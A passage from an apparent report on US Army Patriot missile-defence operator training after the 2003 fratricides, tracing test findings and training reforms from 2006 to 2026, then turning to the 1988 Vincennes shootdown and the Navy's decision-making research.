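Jassey wanted two more reports, one on design and one on training, to show the air defence branch "what right looks like". Hawley and colleagues published the training report in March 2006. Its central idea was deliberate practice, which the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness had identified as the main source of expert skill. Trainees need more than time at the console to become experts. In deliberate practice, a trainee works on a skill over a long period with a coach, who corrects mistakes as they happen and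 has the trainee try again.

The team learned what this requires from the American school for air traffic controllers, which had roughly two instructors for each student in practical training. The instructors were essentially retired controllers acting as tutors. One coached the student in real time while the other checked particular skills.

Hawley and colleagues also wanted the Army to analyse the operator's job from scratch. The old task lists described work that the computer had since taken over, but trainers were tempted to update them instead because a full analysis is slow and expensive. The Defense Science Board had complained in 2003 that the Army rarely did this analysis properly, and called the failure an "original sin" that harms training for the rest of a system's life.

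Performance standards had to change as well. In an air battle, two crews can take steps in different orders and both reach a good result, so a checklist may penalise a sound decision. The team proposed judging crews on the whole job, in benchmark scenarios of known difficulty, with the same standard at the school and in every unit. Soldiers would leave a course when they reached that standard, whereas the Army usually moved a class through at one pace and finished on a fixed date, whatever its members could do.

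Instructors needed recent experience of the job and some ability to teach. The team listed "Everybody's a trainer" as a piece of folk wisdom that harms Army training. It also named the shortage of expert mentors as an obstacle. A branch that qualifies operators in nine months and then moves many of them on will have few experts to teach the next group.

The team also wanted schools and battalions to hold fuller reviews after each exercise, with the same effort that the Army's combat training centres put into theirs. The Army already knew how to run such reviews, and Hawley and colleagues credited that effort with much of the success of the centres, where large units fight mock battles.

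The team's approach to surprises went against another Army habit, the "crawl, walk, run" method, which often shields trainees from failure. People learn quickly from mistakes, so advanced scenarios should force crews to face ambiguous tracks, reconsider and sometimes make mistakes. Crews should rehearse past failures, including fratricides, and try to imagine new ones. Such scenarios lose their value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise them and start to game them. A crew running one scenario a week would need about 17 new ones a year.

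All of this would take more time than the Army allowed, and the team doubted that the Army's personnel system could accommodate the change. The team also quoted Gary Klein and Linda Pierce's warning that most crews could become adaptive but most would not. The recommendations drew on research in other fields and the team's observations of Patriot units, not on a trial with Patriot crews. Several questions remained open, such as whether beginners should first learn on a less automated console. Enough was known to improve feedback and standards immediately, but nobody knew how good Patriot crews would become if the Army adopted the whole programme.

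### The PDB-6 test

Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) was a new version of Patriot's software, written to correct many of the faults that had appeared in 2003. Before its release, the Army planned a limited user test, a type of operational test. Hawley's laboratory took part as the MANPRINT evaluator, so its staff could watch a unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006.

Hawley reported five faults in the preparation:

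- Trainers concentrated on completing scheduled events and paid too little attention to what the soldiers could do afterwards.
- The unit did not focus on the air battle, which was its main task in the test.
- The performance standards were inadequate.
- The training methods did not suit the job.
- Crews received too little feedback after exercises.

Nearly all of these faults appear in the laboratory's training report, but it came out when the unit was already months into its preparation, so the unit's trainers could hardly have built their programme around it. The laboratory also decided that its advice had been too theoretical. In 2007 Hawley and Mares rewrote that advice as a practical guide for battalion commanders and the operations officers who plan training.

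During the test, crews again committed fratricides, this time without real casualties. The conditions that lead to fratricide also returned. The system dropped tracks or wrongly matched them with tracks from other radars, and units lost their network connections. Hawley called these events "all-too-frequent" and saw many of the same human errors as in 2003.

He did not publish a count, so the result is hard to compare with the war. At the illustrative error rate used earlier, a test of ordinary size would probably have produced no fratricides. Several in one test would suggest either that the planners had included many difficult situations, as good testers do, or that the crews and software did much worse than in Iraq.

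The planners also made parts of the test easier by rewriting events to avoid the crews' weaknesses. Rescripting lets a test continue, but it removes the situations in which a weak crew would fail, so the test may have understated how often such a crew would make mistakes in an unscripted battle.

### Why poor preparation makes a test hollow

The term "hollow test", meaning a test that adds no knowledge, comes from GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), which compared Pentagon weapon programmes with the practices of companies such as Boeing and Intel. The auditors found that the companies tested components individually, then together under controlled conditions, and only then tested the whole product in a realistic setting. Weapon programmes tended to leave too much to the last stage. The Army, for example, flight-tested its THAAD missile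 with seekers that nobody had tested on the ground, and the seekers contributed to flight failures.

GAO was writing about hardware, but Hawley applied the idea to crews and argued that test planners should confirm, before a test starts, that soldiers have the skills it requires. In 1990 he and a colleague, E. W. Frederickson, had reviewed a sample of operational tests and found that inadequate soldier preparation was among the most common reasons for failure.

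The difficulty is that a test result depends on the crew as well as the equipment. The following figures are invented. They show how many friendly aircraft a crew might wrongly engage out of every 100 that it tracks:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained crew | 4 | 1 |
| Half-trained crew | 9 | 6 |

In this example the new software is better for both kinds of crew, preventing three errors in every 100 tracks. But suppose the Army tests it only with a half-trained crew, gets six errors, and compares this with the four that well-trained crews made on the old software. The new software then looks worse. An exceptionally good crew can likewise make poor software look safe. Statistical analysis after the test cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of software, because nobody has observed the results needed to do so.

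This limits what anyone, including Hawley, can conclude from the PDB-6 test. The test showed what happened when one unit used the software after the Army's normal preparation, but it could not show how well the software would perform with a competent crew. If other units were going to receive similar preparation, the result was a useful warning about what would happen in the field.

According to Hawley, the Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the test for the Army, went further and concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard at the time prepared them for. The software could therefore be too complex even for soldiers who met that standard. The test alone does not prove this, because the unit had missed its own training goals. It may have made errors because it fell short of the standard, not because the standard was too low.

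Later evidence supports the Center. After testing PDB-6.5, a newer version of Patriot, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which is outside the Army, judged that the system's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley quoted the office's director, J. Michael Gilmore, as finding that the system required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". Because two organisations reached the same judgement on two versions, it is hard to attribute the problem to one badly prepared unit. DOT&E's finding is also the best outside confirmation that the problem the Army board described in 2003 persisted.

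### The pressure to release PDB-6

Hawley's team met what he called "enormous pressure" to support a conditional materiel release, which would give units the software on a promise to fix the remaining problems later. The request for release contained what Hawley described as the usual assurances that all was well, and little about the human errors and poor training that the test had revealed.

Going ahead with PDB-6 had some justification, because it corrected known faults and a delay would have left crews with the software that had misidentified the Tornado and the F/A-18. But the promise to fix things later was doubtful, because the Army had not yet dealt with similar training problems that had come up in earlier tests and in the war. The promise was also weaker for training than for equipment, because the evaluator believed it could not demand a training plan.

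Hawley is the only public source for the pressure, but GAO had described why it might arise. A Pentagon programme can lose its funding after a bad test result, so managers have reasons to postpone difficult tests and not to be fully open about the results. At Boeing, the manager of the 777 airliner programme regarded test problems as "gems to be mined", because the company saved money by finding them early. GAO did not study Patriot's software, and its explanation covers only part of what happened. It could explain why a programme manager who fears for the budget would call a human error a training issue, but not why the training commands then left the issue alone.

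### What improved

The test also let the Army try a different way of controlling Patriot. The proposed fire coordination center would sit in the battalion's command post and work somewhat like the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. Its staff would take over the decision to fire from the crews in the existing pair of vans at battery and battalion level. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement safely.

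The new center had to give decision-makers a better picture of the air battle, and do so fast enough to stop a ballistic missile. More people can catch more errors, but they also need time to talk, and Patriot crews sometimes have only seconds. The test unit's poor preparation undermined the evidence on whether the center could meet both requirements, because nobody could tell whether any weakness came from the center or from soldiers who had not learned to use it.

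Another change addressed the hazard that had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. After 2003, some units still put their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. The Army replaced this workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley described it as a step back from fully automatic operation. The team was mildly surprised to find that each design improvement created a need for more training, because it changed how crews used the system.

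The laboratory and the air defence school also tried out the training they had in mind, and Hawley and three colleagues reported on the trial in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007). The trial addressed a gap in the middle of the normal training sequence. Patriot's consoles have a built-in training mode for use in the unit, and a separate facility lets crews practise with the outside headquarters and sensors they would have in combat. Staff there often found that crews arrived needing extensive remedial training before they could use the facility. The team believed the built-in mode was poorly suited to teaching the intermediate skills these crews lacked.

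The demonstration gave soldiers from an operational battalion a stand-alone simulator, new teaching modules and expert military operators as instructors. The instructors used deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part. The organisers wanted to learn what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. Hawley later wrote that the results were positive on all three points, but he gave no scores in that account and mentioned no comparison group. The people who reported the success had also designed the training. In 2007 Hawley called the demonstration only a "tentative first step".

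The demonstration did change what the Army bought. The air defence branch had been wary of stand-alone trainers for units but became more receptive afterwards, and units became able to acquire them. Hawley wrote in 2011 that there had been little follow-up on deliberate practice itself.

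## Patriot training from 2007 to 2026

The PDB-6 test continued into early 2007. In its annual report chapter *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007), DOT&E found that PDB-6 had increased some operators' workload and that some operations needed expertise that "exceeded the current Army training standard". DOT&E thus agreed with the Army Evaluation Center about PDB-6 three years before DOT&E criticised the training for PDB-6.5. But neither of DOT&E's two new recommendations in 2007 concerned training.

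### The test office's record

DOT&E reports on major weapons programmes by US fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. Its Patriot chapters from 2007 to 2019 contain the following on operator training.

| Fiscal year | Operational test behind the finding | Finding on operators | Recommendation on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | PDB-6 | Some operations needed expertise above the Army's standard | None |
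| 2008 | None | Procedural errors in one tracking test, which the Army then corrected | Try out tactics and training before the next operational test |
| 2009 | None | No overall finding | Test all of Patriot's critical tasks before the PDB-7 test |
| 2010 | PDB-6.5 | Complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training" | Improve training |
| 2011 | None | No new finding | Still open |
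| 2012 | PDB-7, early results | Training "remains inadequate" | Still open |
| 2013 | PDB-7 | Training "remains inadequate" | Still open |
| 2014 | No new test | Training "remains inadequate", with no money to fix it | Still open |
| 2015 | PDB-7, repeated | Training "remained inadequate" | Still open |
| 2016 | PDB-7, repeated | Training "remained inadequate" | Still open |
| 2017 | PDB-8 | Training "remained inadequate" | Still open |
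| 2018 | PDB-8 | "Long-standing shortfalls in reliability and training" | No longer listed, with no reason given |
| 2019 | None on training | None; the chapter covers cybersecurity | None |

Every year from 2012 to 2017, DOT&E wrote in almost the same words that training was "inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". The entries from 2012 to 2016 all depend on one operational test, so there is less evidence than the repetition suggests. The whole record contains four such tests, held between 2006 and 2017, and DOT&E found the training deficient in each.

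The public chapters give no scores and do not define a complex engagement, so outsiders cannot tell how far the crews fell short or whether training improved. The software changed between tests, and crews could have been better prepared in 2017 than in 2006 but still not well enough for a harder job. The best clue comes from 2018, when DOT&E judged PDB-8 about as suitable for field use as PDB-7, with the training shortfall continuing. It put the details in a classified report.

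The PDB-7 test also suffered from the problem Hawley had seen in 2006. Many of the test unit's experienced operators moved to units that were about to deploy, which left many beginners and wide differences in skill. DOT&E called the transfers understandable but asked the Army to limit them in future tests, a request that was still open in 2017. DOT&E believed the transfers had worsened an existing training problem, and the PDB-8 result supports that view.

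Some of the crews' difficulties came from the procedures they had learned, and more drilling in those procedures would not have helped. In May 2009 the Army held an experiment at Fort Bliss to check Patriot's critical tasks against the new software, but cut it short for lack of time and money. According to DOT&E's 2009 chapter, the Army confirmed 19 of 102 tasks as they stood, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test the remaining 18. DOT&E later found that the procedures crews used against some threats in the PDB-6.5 test made the system perform worse, because the Army had not examined its procedures thoroughly.

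The software still needed competent supervision. During development tests of PDB-6.5, Patriot sometimes misclassified targets and engaged some it should not have.

### What the Army chose not to fund

In the 2014 *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, DOT&E wrote that there was no money to fix the training and that management had decided to "accept the risk to the operational test assessment". The office did not identify the managers. As DOT&E described it, the risk was that the next test would go badly. The test of PDB-8 led to the same criticism three years later, and its data later supported the decisions to issue PDB-8 to units and begin full-rate production of a new interceptor.

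The Army was willing to postpone hardware repairs as well as training. Patriot's radar was too unreliable to meet the requirement, but the programme office planned to replace it only after the test, and there was no money for an earlier fix. The Army had nonetheless dealt satisfactorily with 14 of the 23 earlier recommendations that DOT&E was tracking, though training was among the nine that remained.

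Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training* reported that GAO had found slow overhauls of Patriot equipment were hampering soldiers' training, and that it wanted the Army to re-examine the overhaul schedule.

### What the tests left out

Patriot hit all five of its targets in the PDB-8 flight tests. Such results show that the radar, software and missiles can work together, but they are little evidence of whether a crew can stay alert for hours or recognise a friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabelled.

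From 2012, DOT&E asked the Army to launch test targets without warning and within longer periods, so that crews would not know when to expect them. In the August 2012 flight test, crews were not supposed to know when targets were launched, but a mistake let them overhear the test range's radio during the launches. DOT&E also wanted Patriot tested in joint exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons, in airspace like that over Iraq, where the 2003 errors happened. It first recommended this in 2005, and the recommendation was still open in 2017.

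### The 2012 case study

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied how weapons programmes handle training. Its researchers first searched more than 4,000 technical documents and 500 GAO reports, and found 26 cases in which training fell short of what was possible. They sorted these shortfalls into four kinds:

- **Knowledge gap:** nobody has yet proved that a training practice works for the system.
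- **Awareness gap:** the practice is proven, but the programme has not applied it.
- **Implementation gap:** the programme tried the practice, but it did not work properly.
- **Commitment gap:** people recognise the practice but do not apply it because of policy, cost, schedule or similar obstacles.

The institute then examined five programmes more closely, including Patriot. Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, concluded that the Army had upgraded the system for more than 20 years without upgrading the training to match. Their account of the 2003 war relies heavily on Hawley's 2007 review, so it adds little independent support for his explanation. The chapter is more useful for the older research it collects, much of it by people outside Hawley's team.

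The Army had early warnings about Patriot's built-in training software. During an operational test reported in 1982, researchers surveyed and interviewed 85 service members. Battalion personnel rated all four training programs poor to fair, and crews said they could not use the software to train operators or diagnose weaknesses. In 1988 a review covering three military services found that trainees soon learned where and when the targets would appear. The software gave no automated feedback, and instructors could not pause or replay a scenario to explain a mistake.

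In the late 1980s, the company Bolt, Beranek & Newman built an experimental Patriot trainer that compared a student's actions with an expert's during a simulated battle and explained the difference in text. Brooks and colleagues wrote that the Army could have developed such systems further but did not.

They also reported that the Army had originally treated fighting an air battle as a single operator task with 10 steps and 109 sub-steps. One sub-step was to confirm that training in IFF procedures had taken place, which does not show whether the operator understood them. A standard model of how skills fade predicted that operators would quickly forget such a long procedure if they did not practise it. The Army later divided the task into smaller ones.

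Adelman and colleagues tested 28 Patriot crews in a simulator in 1997. Training in communication did not improve their performance. Crews who had worked together for more hours did better, but only on the kinds of task they routinely practised. The advantage disappeared when they faced unknown aircraft about which the evidence conflicted. This supports the argument for training crews on varied and difficult scenarios rather than simply giving them more time together.

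The other study, a 1992 report by the research organisation RAND, tested almost all of the Army's enlisted Patriot operators on simulated air battles. Scoring one category higher on the Army's aptitude test made at least as much difference to performance as an extra year of experience or frequent training. Choosing operators with higher aptitude scores might therefore have helped as much as training them more. But the testing began in 1988, before the Gulf War had made automatic mode routine, so the results may not predict who supervises a largely automatic system well.

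Brooks and colleagues recommended that every hardware or software upgrade come with matching training, and that the Army apply the lessons of Patriot to THAAD. Their four categories also help to interpret DOT&E's record. The lack of funding in 2014 points to a commitment gap. However, the public evidence for the coached practice that Hawley's team favoured consisted mainly of research in other fields and one small demonstration. The Army therefore also had a knowledge gap, which funding more courses would not have closed without a trial of what worked.

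### A different way to decide what to teach

The commandant of the air defence school and the head of MANPRINT at Army headquarters asked the Army Research Institute, which studies personnel and training, for a better way to work out what operators of highly automated systems need to learn. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) reported on the first of three planned phases of the work.

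Before anyone designs a course, a front-end analysis establishes what people need to learn. The Army usually does this by dividing a mission into tasks, and the tasks into steps with a standard for each. Cobb and colleagues thought this method neglected the points where people must make decisions or coordinate. They considered two ways to supplement it with an analysis of the crew as a team. One added a study of events during a mission, and the other added a study of how much expertise each job required.

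They recommended the version based on expertise. For example, if the school wanted to teach crews to deal with a doubtful track, a task analysis would list the checks in order. A team analysis would also identify who needs to tell whom about the doubt, and an analysis of expertise would identify what an experienced officer notices that a beginner misses.

In March 2014, the school approved a trial of the method in Patriot's air battle training. The approval shows that its leaders took the criticism seriously, but it was for a research project, not a new course. The outcome of the trial is unclear from the public record. Cobb and colleagues had reviewed existing research, including Hawley's, instead of testing crews, but they observed that the school still taught by the traditional task-based method.

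### A trainer for judgement

A second project at the institute, which ran from September 2014 to May 2016, produced a set of lessons that crews could use on an ordinary computer. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) described the lessons in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. They started from the premise that most air defenders learned technical operations at the expense of decision-making, and acquired judgement only over a career.

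The researchers asked experienced Patriot soldiers which events forced them to make a decision. They built scenarios around those events in an imaginary campaign set in the south-eastern United States, using only unclassified information. Trainees saw a developing situation, chose what to do and got feedback. The lessons did not imitate Patriot's classified functions, and the team concluded that a realistic problem mattered more for this training than a realistic console.

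Enlisted operators and warrant officers from a brigade at Fort Bragg rated their own skills before and after trying the trainer. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the increase was statistically significant in six. Self-ratings are weak evidence because people who enjoy a lesson may overestimate what it taught them. The ratings also don't measure whether the soldiers would catch a misclassified aircraft at a real console.

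The institute briefed the school's leaders in October 2016. It gave copies of the tool to the school, instructors on an advanced warrant officer course, an evaluation team at Fort Bliss and two operational headquarters, but distribution alone does not show that they used it.

### What crews thought was dangerous

The institute also sponsored a study of the demands on people who supervise Patriot. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators, and observed nine training sessions and after-action reviews. They asked each soldier to rank eight known problems from the research literature by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 being the most harmful.

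An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average score, at 6.9. Failing to put together the information needed to follow the battle scored 5.6, not understanding one's own role in it scored 5.1, and problems in identifying tracks scored 3.8. Automation bias, which Hawley's team had put near the centre of its explanation of what happened in 2003, scored only 3.0.

The low score for automation bias may be encouraging. Most of the soldiers said they would not simply accept the system's recommendation to fire, because the Army had stressed the consequences of trusting it blindly. This is some of the best evidence from outside Hawley's team that crews learned a lesson from 2003. However, warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suggested that people who know the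 system better may see more ways it can mislead them, but their groups were too small to test this statistically.

The interviews also suggest that warning operators not to trust the machine is not enough. An operator who does not know how a fault or a setting affects the display may see no reason to question a wrong picture. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, especially on deployments, and that understanding it took a lot of training beyond certification.

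They disagreed about another hazard from 2003, losing track of which mode the system is in. Some dismissed it because their training covered it, while others ranked it higher because it could lead to fratricide. Its average score was 4.3.

The study measured soldiers' opinions rather than their performance, and the researchers chose the eight problems that the soldiers ranked. Still, these soldiers do the job, and their emphasis on understanding the system agrees with what the Army board and DOT&E had found about expertise.

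Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes. One was to teach operators why the system behaves as it does, since the Army mainly taught and tested the procedures for changing settings. Another was to teach each operator early how the crew, the computer and the higher headquarters fit together. They also suggested team exercises away from the console, in which soldiers would work out the indirect consequences of their actions.

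Another proposal was to add standard measures of underlying skills to crew evaluations. Assessors commonly looked at outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided fratricide, but a crew can get a good outcome through luck or because the scenario was easy. An assessor could also record, for example, whether an operator checked a doubtful track against information from another radar, even if the computer turned out to be right.

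Alertness was the hardest skill to train. Crews on deployment typically worked shifts of 12 to 24 hours but rarely watched their screens for that long at their home bases. A two-hour exercise full of targets could not prepare them for a day-long shift with none.

### What had changed by 2017

In 2017, Hawley thought the most important reform was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added lessons about past incidents and about questioning the computer, as well as more oversight of the decisions that lead to a launch. He judged that it had partly corrected its dependence on rote drill.

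He also found that the Army had not substantially lengthened school courses or unit training. Most of the changes were additions to old courses, and the Army had not put the recommended new methods into practice. Soldiers still left air battle jobs before they became proficient.

Other sources support Hawley on course length. The basic course for enlisted operators grew by only about a week between 2006 and 2012, when Brooks and colleagues reported that it lasted 20 weeks, and in 2019 it was no longer than that. These figures don't cover officers' courses or the hours that units spend training. On teaching methods, the teams from two Army Research Institute projects, who visited the school or consulted its staff, described much the same emphasis on tasks and technical knowledge as Hawley did, though both teams had read his work.

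Some of the added oversight came from outside the Army. Since the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force has required one of its own authorities to approve every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley objected that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Such a rule can protect friendly aircraft from a poorly trained crew, so a period without fratricides would be weak evidence that the crews had improved.

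The Army mainly cites advanced courses and better simulators as evidence of progress. Besides Patriot Top Gun, it had developed a Master Gunner course by 2006. New tabletop trainers replaced the old classroom simulator at the school, and the Army began to use its reconfigurable simulator as a training device in 2007. These are improvements, but an advanced course raises the standard of the people selected for it, who may then teach others. It does not by itself raise the standard at which a new operator joins a crew. In Drzymala and colleagues' sample, trainers averaged 13 years' experience with Patriot and crew members averaged 2.9.

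New simulators can also introduce faults. In 2016, DOT&E found that the training software for PDB-8 sometimes produced false alerts and displayed scripted targets incorrectly. A crew might learn from this that the screen can be wrong, but from errors that the real system did not necessarily make.

### The move to IBCS

The Army's new Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other sensors through a shared network. In a flight test in November 2015, a Patriot interceptor destroyed a low-flying cruise missile using data from a separate Sentinel radar. A crew that depends on a distant radar has more information than an isolated Patriot battery, such as the one that shot down the Tornado, but it also has to understand more ways that information can be wrong.

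In an early operational test of IBCS in 2016, DOT&E could assess operators only on basic air defence missions, partly because the software was immature and unstable and partly because of "a lack of training for operators on new equipment". Hawley wrote in 2017 that he saw the programmes for Patriot's successors leaving human problems until late in development, as Patriot's had.

The Army completed another operational test of IBCS in October 2022. DOT&E's evaluation, which informed a production decision in April 2023, is classified, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. So the public cannot compare how well crews were prepared in 2016 and 2022. The same difficulty affects recent versions of Patriot. DOT&E's list of reports for fiscal 2024 includes one from December 2023 on a limited user test of PDB-8.1, but gives only its title and date.

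A follow-on test of IBCS ended in October 2025 with a flight test in which the system helped defeat two cruise missiles, according to Defense Daily's *Army Uses IBCS To Help Defeat Cruise Missile Threats*. Like Patriot's earlier flight tests, this one provides better evidence about the equipment than about the crews' ability to handle ambiguous tracks.

Many soldiers will continue to work in the older arrangement. In August, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described Patriot's engagement control station as the only crewed part of a unit, typically with three operators, one of whom handles communications.

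Neither the new command above the air defence school nor the 14W specialty planned for October 2026 necessarily gives operators more practice at supervising an air battle. The new specialty could even reduce that practice, because its soldiers have to learn THAAD as well as Patriot. The effect depends on how long the new course is, how it divides time between the two systems, and whether soldiers specialise after they reach their units.

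### What became of the recommendations

The table covers the main recommendations since 2004. "Unknown" means that the public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Recommendation | Evidence of action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give soldiers more control over firing (Defense Science Board and Hawley's team, 2004) | Weapon Safe control; more oversight of launch decisions | Partly done |
| Raise the level of expertise (Army board and Hawley's team) | Advanced courses for selected people; basic enlisted course about one week longer in 2019 than in 2006 | Mostly not done by 2017; unknown since |
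| Train with confusing scenarios and surprises (Defense Science Board) | Incidents like those of 2003 added, but crews still made errors when tests departed from the script | Partly done |
| Use deliberate practice with expert coaches (Hawley and colleagues, 2006) | One demonstration in 2007; simulators became available to units | Not adopted by 2017; unknown since |
| Analyse the operator's job afresh (Hawley and colleagues, 2006) | 46 tasks rewritten in 2009; school approved a trial of a new method in 2014 | Begun; result unknown |
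| Improve Patriot training (DOT&E, 2010) | No money in 2014; shortfall continued in 2018, when the recommendation left the list | Unresolved in 2018; unknown since |
| Upgrade training with each system upgrade (Brooks and colleagues, 2012) | PDB-8 had its own training software, with faults; training still inadequate in the PDB-8 test | Not achieved by 2017; unknown since |
| Keep experienced soldiers in test units (DOT&E, 2012) | Still open in 2017 | Unknown since |
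| Supplement existing courses with the cognitive skills trainer (Graves and colleagues, 2017) | Copies sent to the school and units | Distributed; use unknown |
| Teach why the system behaves as it does, and measure supervisory skills (Drzymala and colleagues, 2019) | No public evidence of adoption | Unknown |

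## Aegis warships from the Vincennes to the 2017 reviews

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted a computer that was wrong, the Vincennes crew acted on mistaken reports even though the ship's computer had the right information. The Navy responded with years of experiments on how crews make decisions, an effort the Army did not match after its own shootdowns. But in the 2000s, the Navy cut back the schooling and crews that training in such decisions depends on.

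### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the radar tracked and what many of the operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and his two senior advisers did at theirs.

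The airliner took off 27 minutes late, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A round was stuck in one of the ship's guns, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center. The airport also served Iran's military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. During the seven-minute flight, the crew came to believe several things that did not match the system's data.

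| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | A Mode III code, which any aircraft can send | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3.4 miles from the centre | Away from the usual airliner track and moving to attack |
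| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

The F-14 report probably began with a mistake in using the transponder equipment. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway. The equipment read replies from a small area around the selected aircraft, but the operator had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. It remained over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and the crew kept that identification.

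In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track reports to the command team, reported that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why someone would report the opposite of what the console showed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening unconsciously distort new evidence to fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up the two figures. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

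The captain's air warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking it, although the correct altitude was available on his console. He later said he knew the operators were reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and the large screens he used could not show altitude.

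Some people read the situation correctly. One officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two operators thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged the aircraft harmless, but Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gunfight and did not have the airliner heading towards it.

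The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an attacker could also have been climbing and there was no time to resolve the other doubts. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also played down the errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. If Crowe was right, the command team would have needed a way to weigh conflicting signs within a minute or so, as well as operators trained to read their consoles accurately, to save the airliner.

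### What the investigation found about training

Fogarty concluded that the crew was adequately trained. The Vincennes held the Navy's top readiness ratings for training and personnel before it left home and again when it joined the Gulf force. Its captain and senior officers testified that they had been well prepared.

Other findings in the same report make this conclusion less reassuring. The Navy had sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so it left a fleet exercise early and missed two others that ships normally completed first. It made up some of the practice in four days of training off the Philippines, where one exercise required the crew to pick out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic. For the Gulf, the captain had also moved his best air warfare officer into the adviser's seat and given that officer's old post to someone who had not finished qualifying for it. The medical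 team thought that the coordinator saw this replacement as weak and took over as an informal leader, and that everyone then accepted the coordinator's reports. The ship had this weakness in a key position despite its top ratings.

The recommendations covered displays as well as people. Fogarty wanted the large screens to be able to show altitude and the Navy to look into making the transponder equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically. He also asked the Navy to review how it trained operators on that equipment and to study the effects of stress. Crews also needed to practise among simulated airliners, for example with some target drones flying like commercial aircraft during live missile exercises. Crist added that battle simulations should measure how people perform when overloaded.

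The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that GAO also complained about stress training for Aegis operators around the time these findings became public. The main recommendations on training went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, whose responsibilities included both ships and training. They therefore had a better chance of being carried out than the Defense Science Board's advice on Patriot, which went to an acquisition official.

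Like the Army board in 2003, the Navy's reviewers argued over whether to blame an individual. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist gave the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for passing on information without checking it, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter and Carlucci agreed.

### The research on decisions under stress

The Navy's main research response was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme that ran for about nine years under the Office of Naval Research. Navy laboratories, universities and companies took part, so its findings come from more than one team, unlike much of the Patriot evidence.

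The researchers began by watching experienced officers handle difficult simulated situations with their existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes errors much like those on the Vincennes. Officers mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Since experienced officers made these errors in a simulator, the errors of 1988 were probably not unique to the Vincennes crew.

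An analysis of how officers assessed a situation found that 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to something they had seen before. They constructed a new explanation in only 12 per cent. Matching is fast, but it can go wrong when an airliner resembles an expected attack.

Morrison and colleagues designed a new display around these habits. One part plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so officers did not have to remember whether it had been climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it, but the officers still made the decision.

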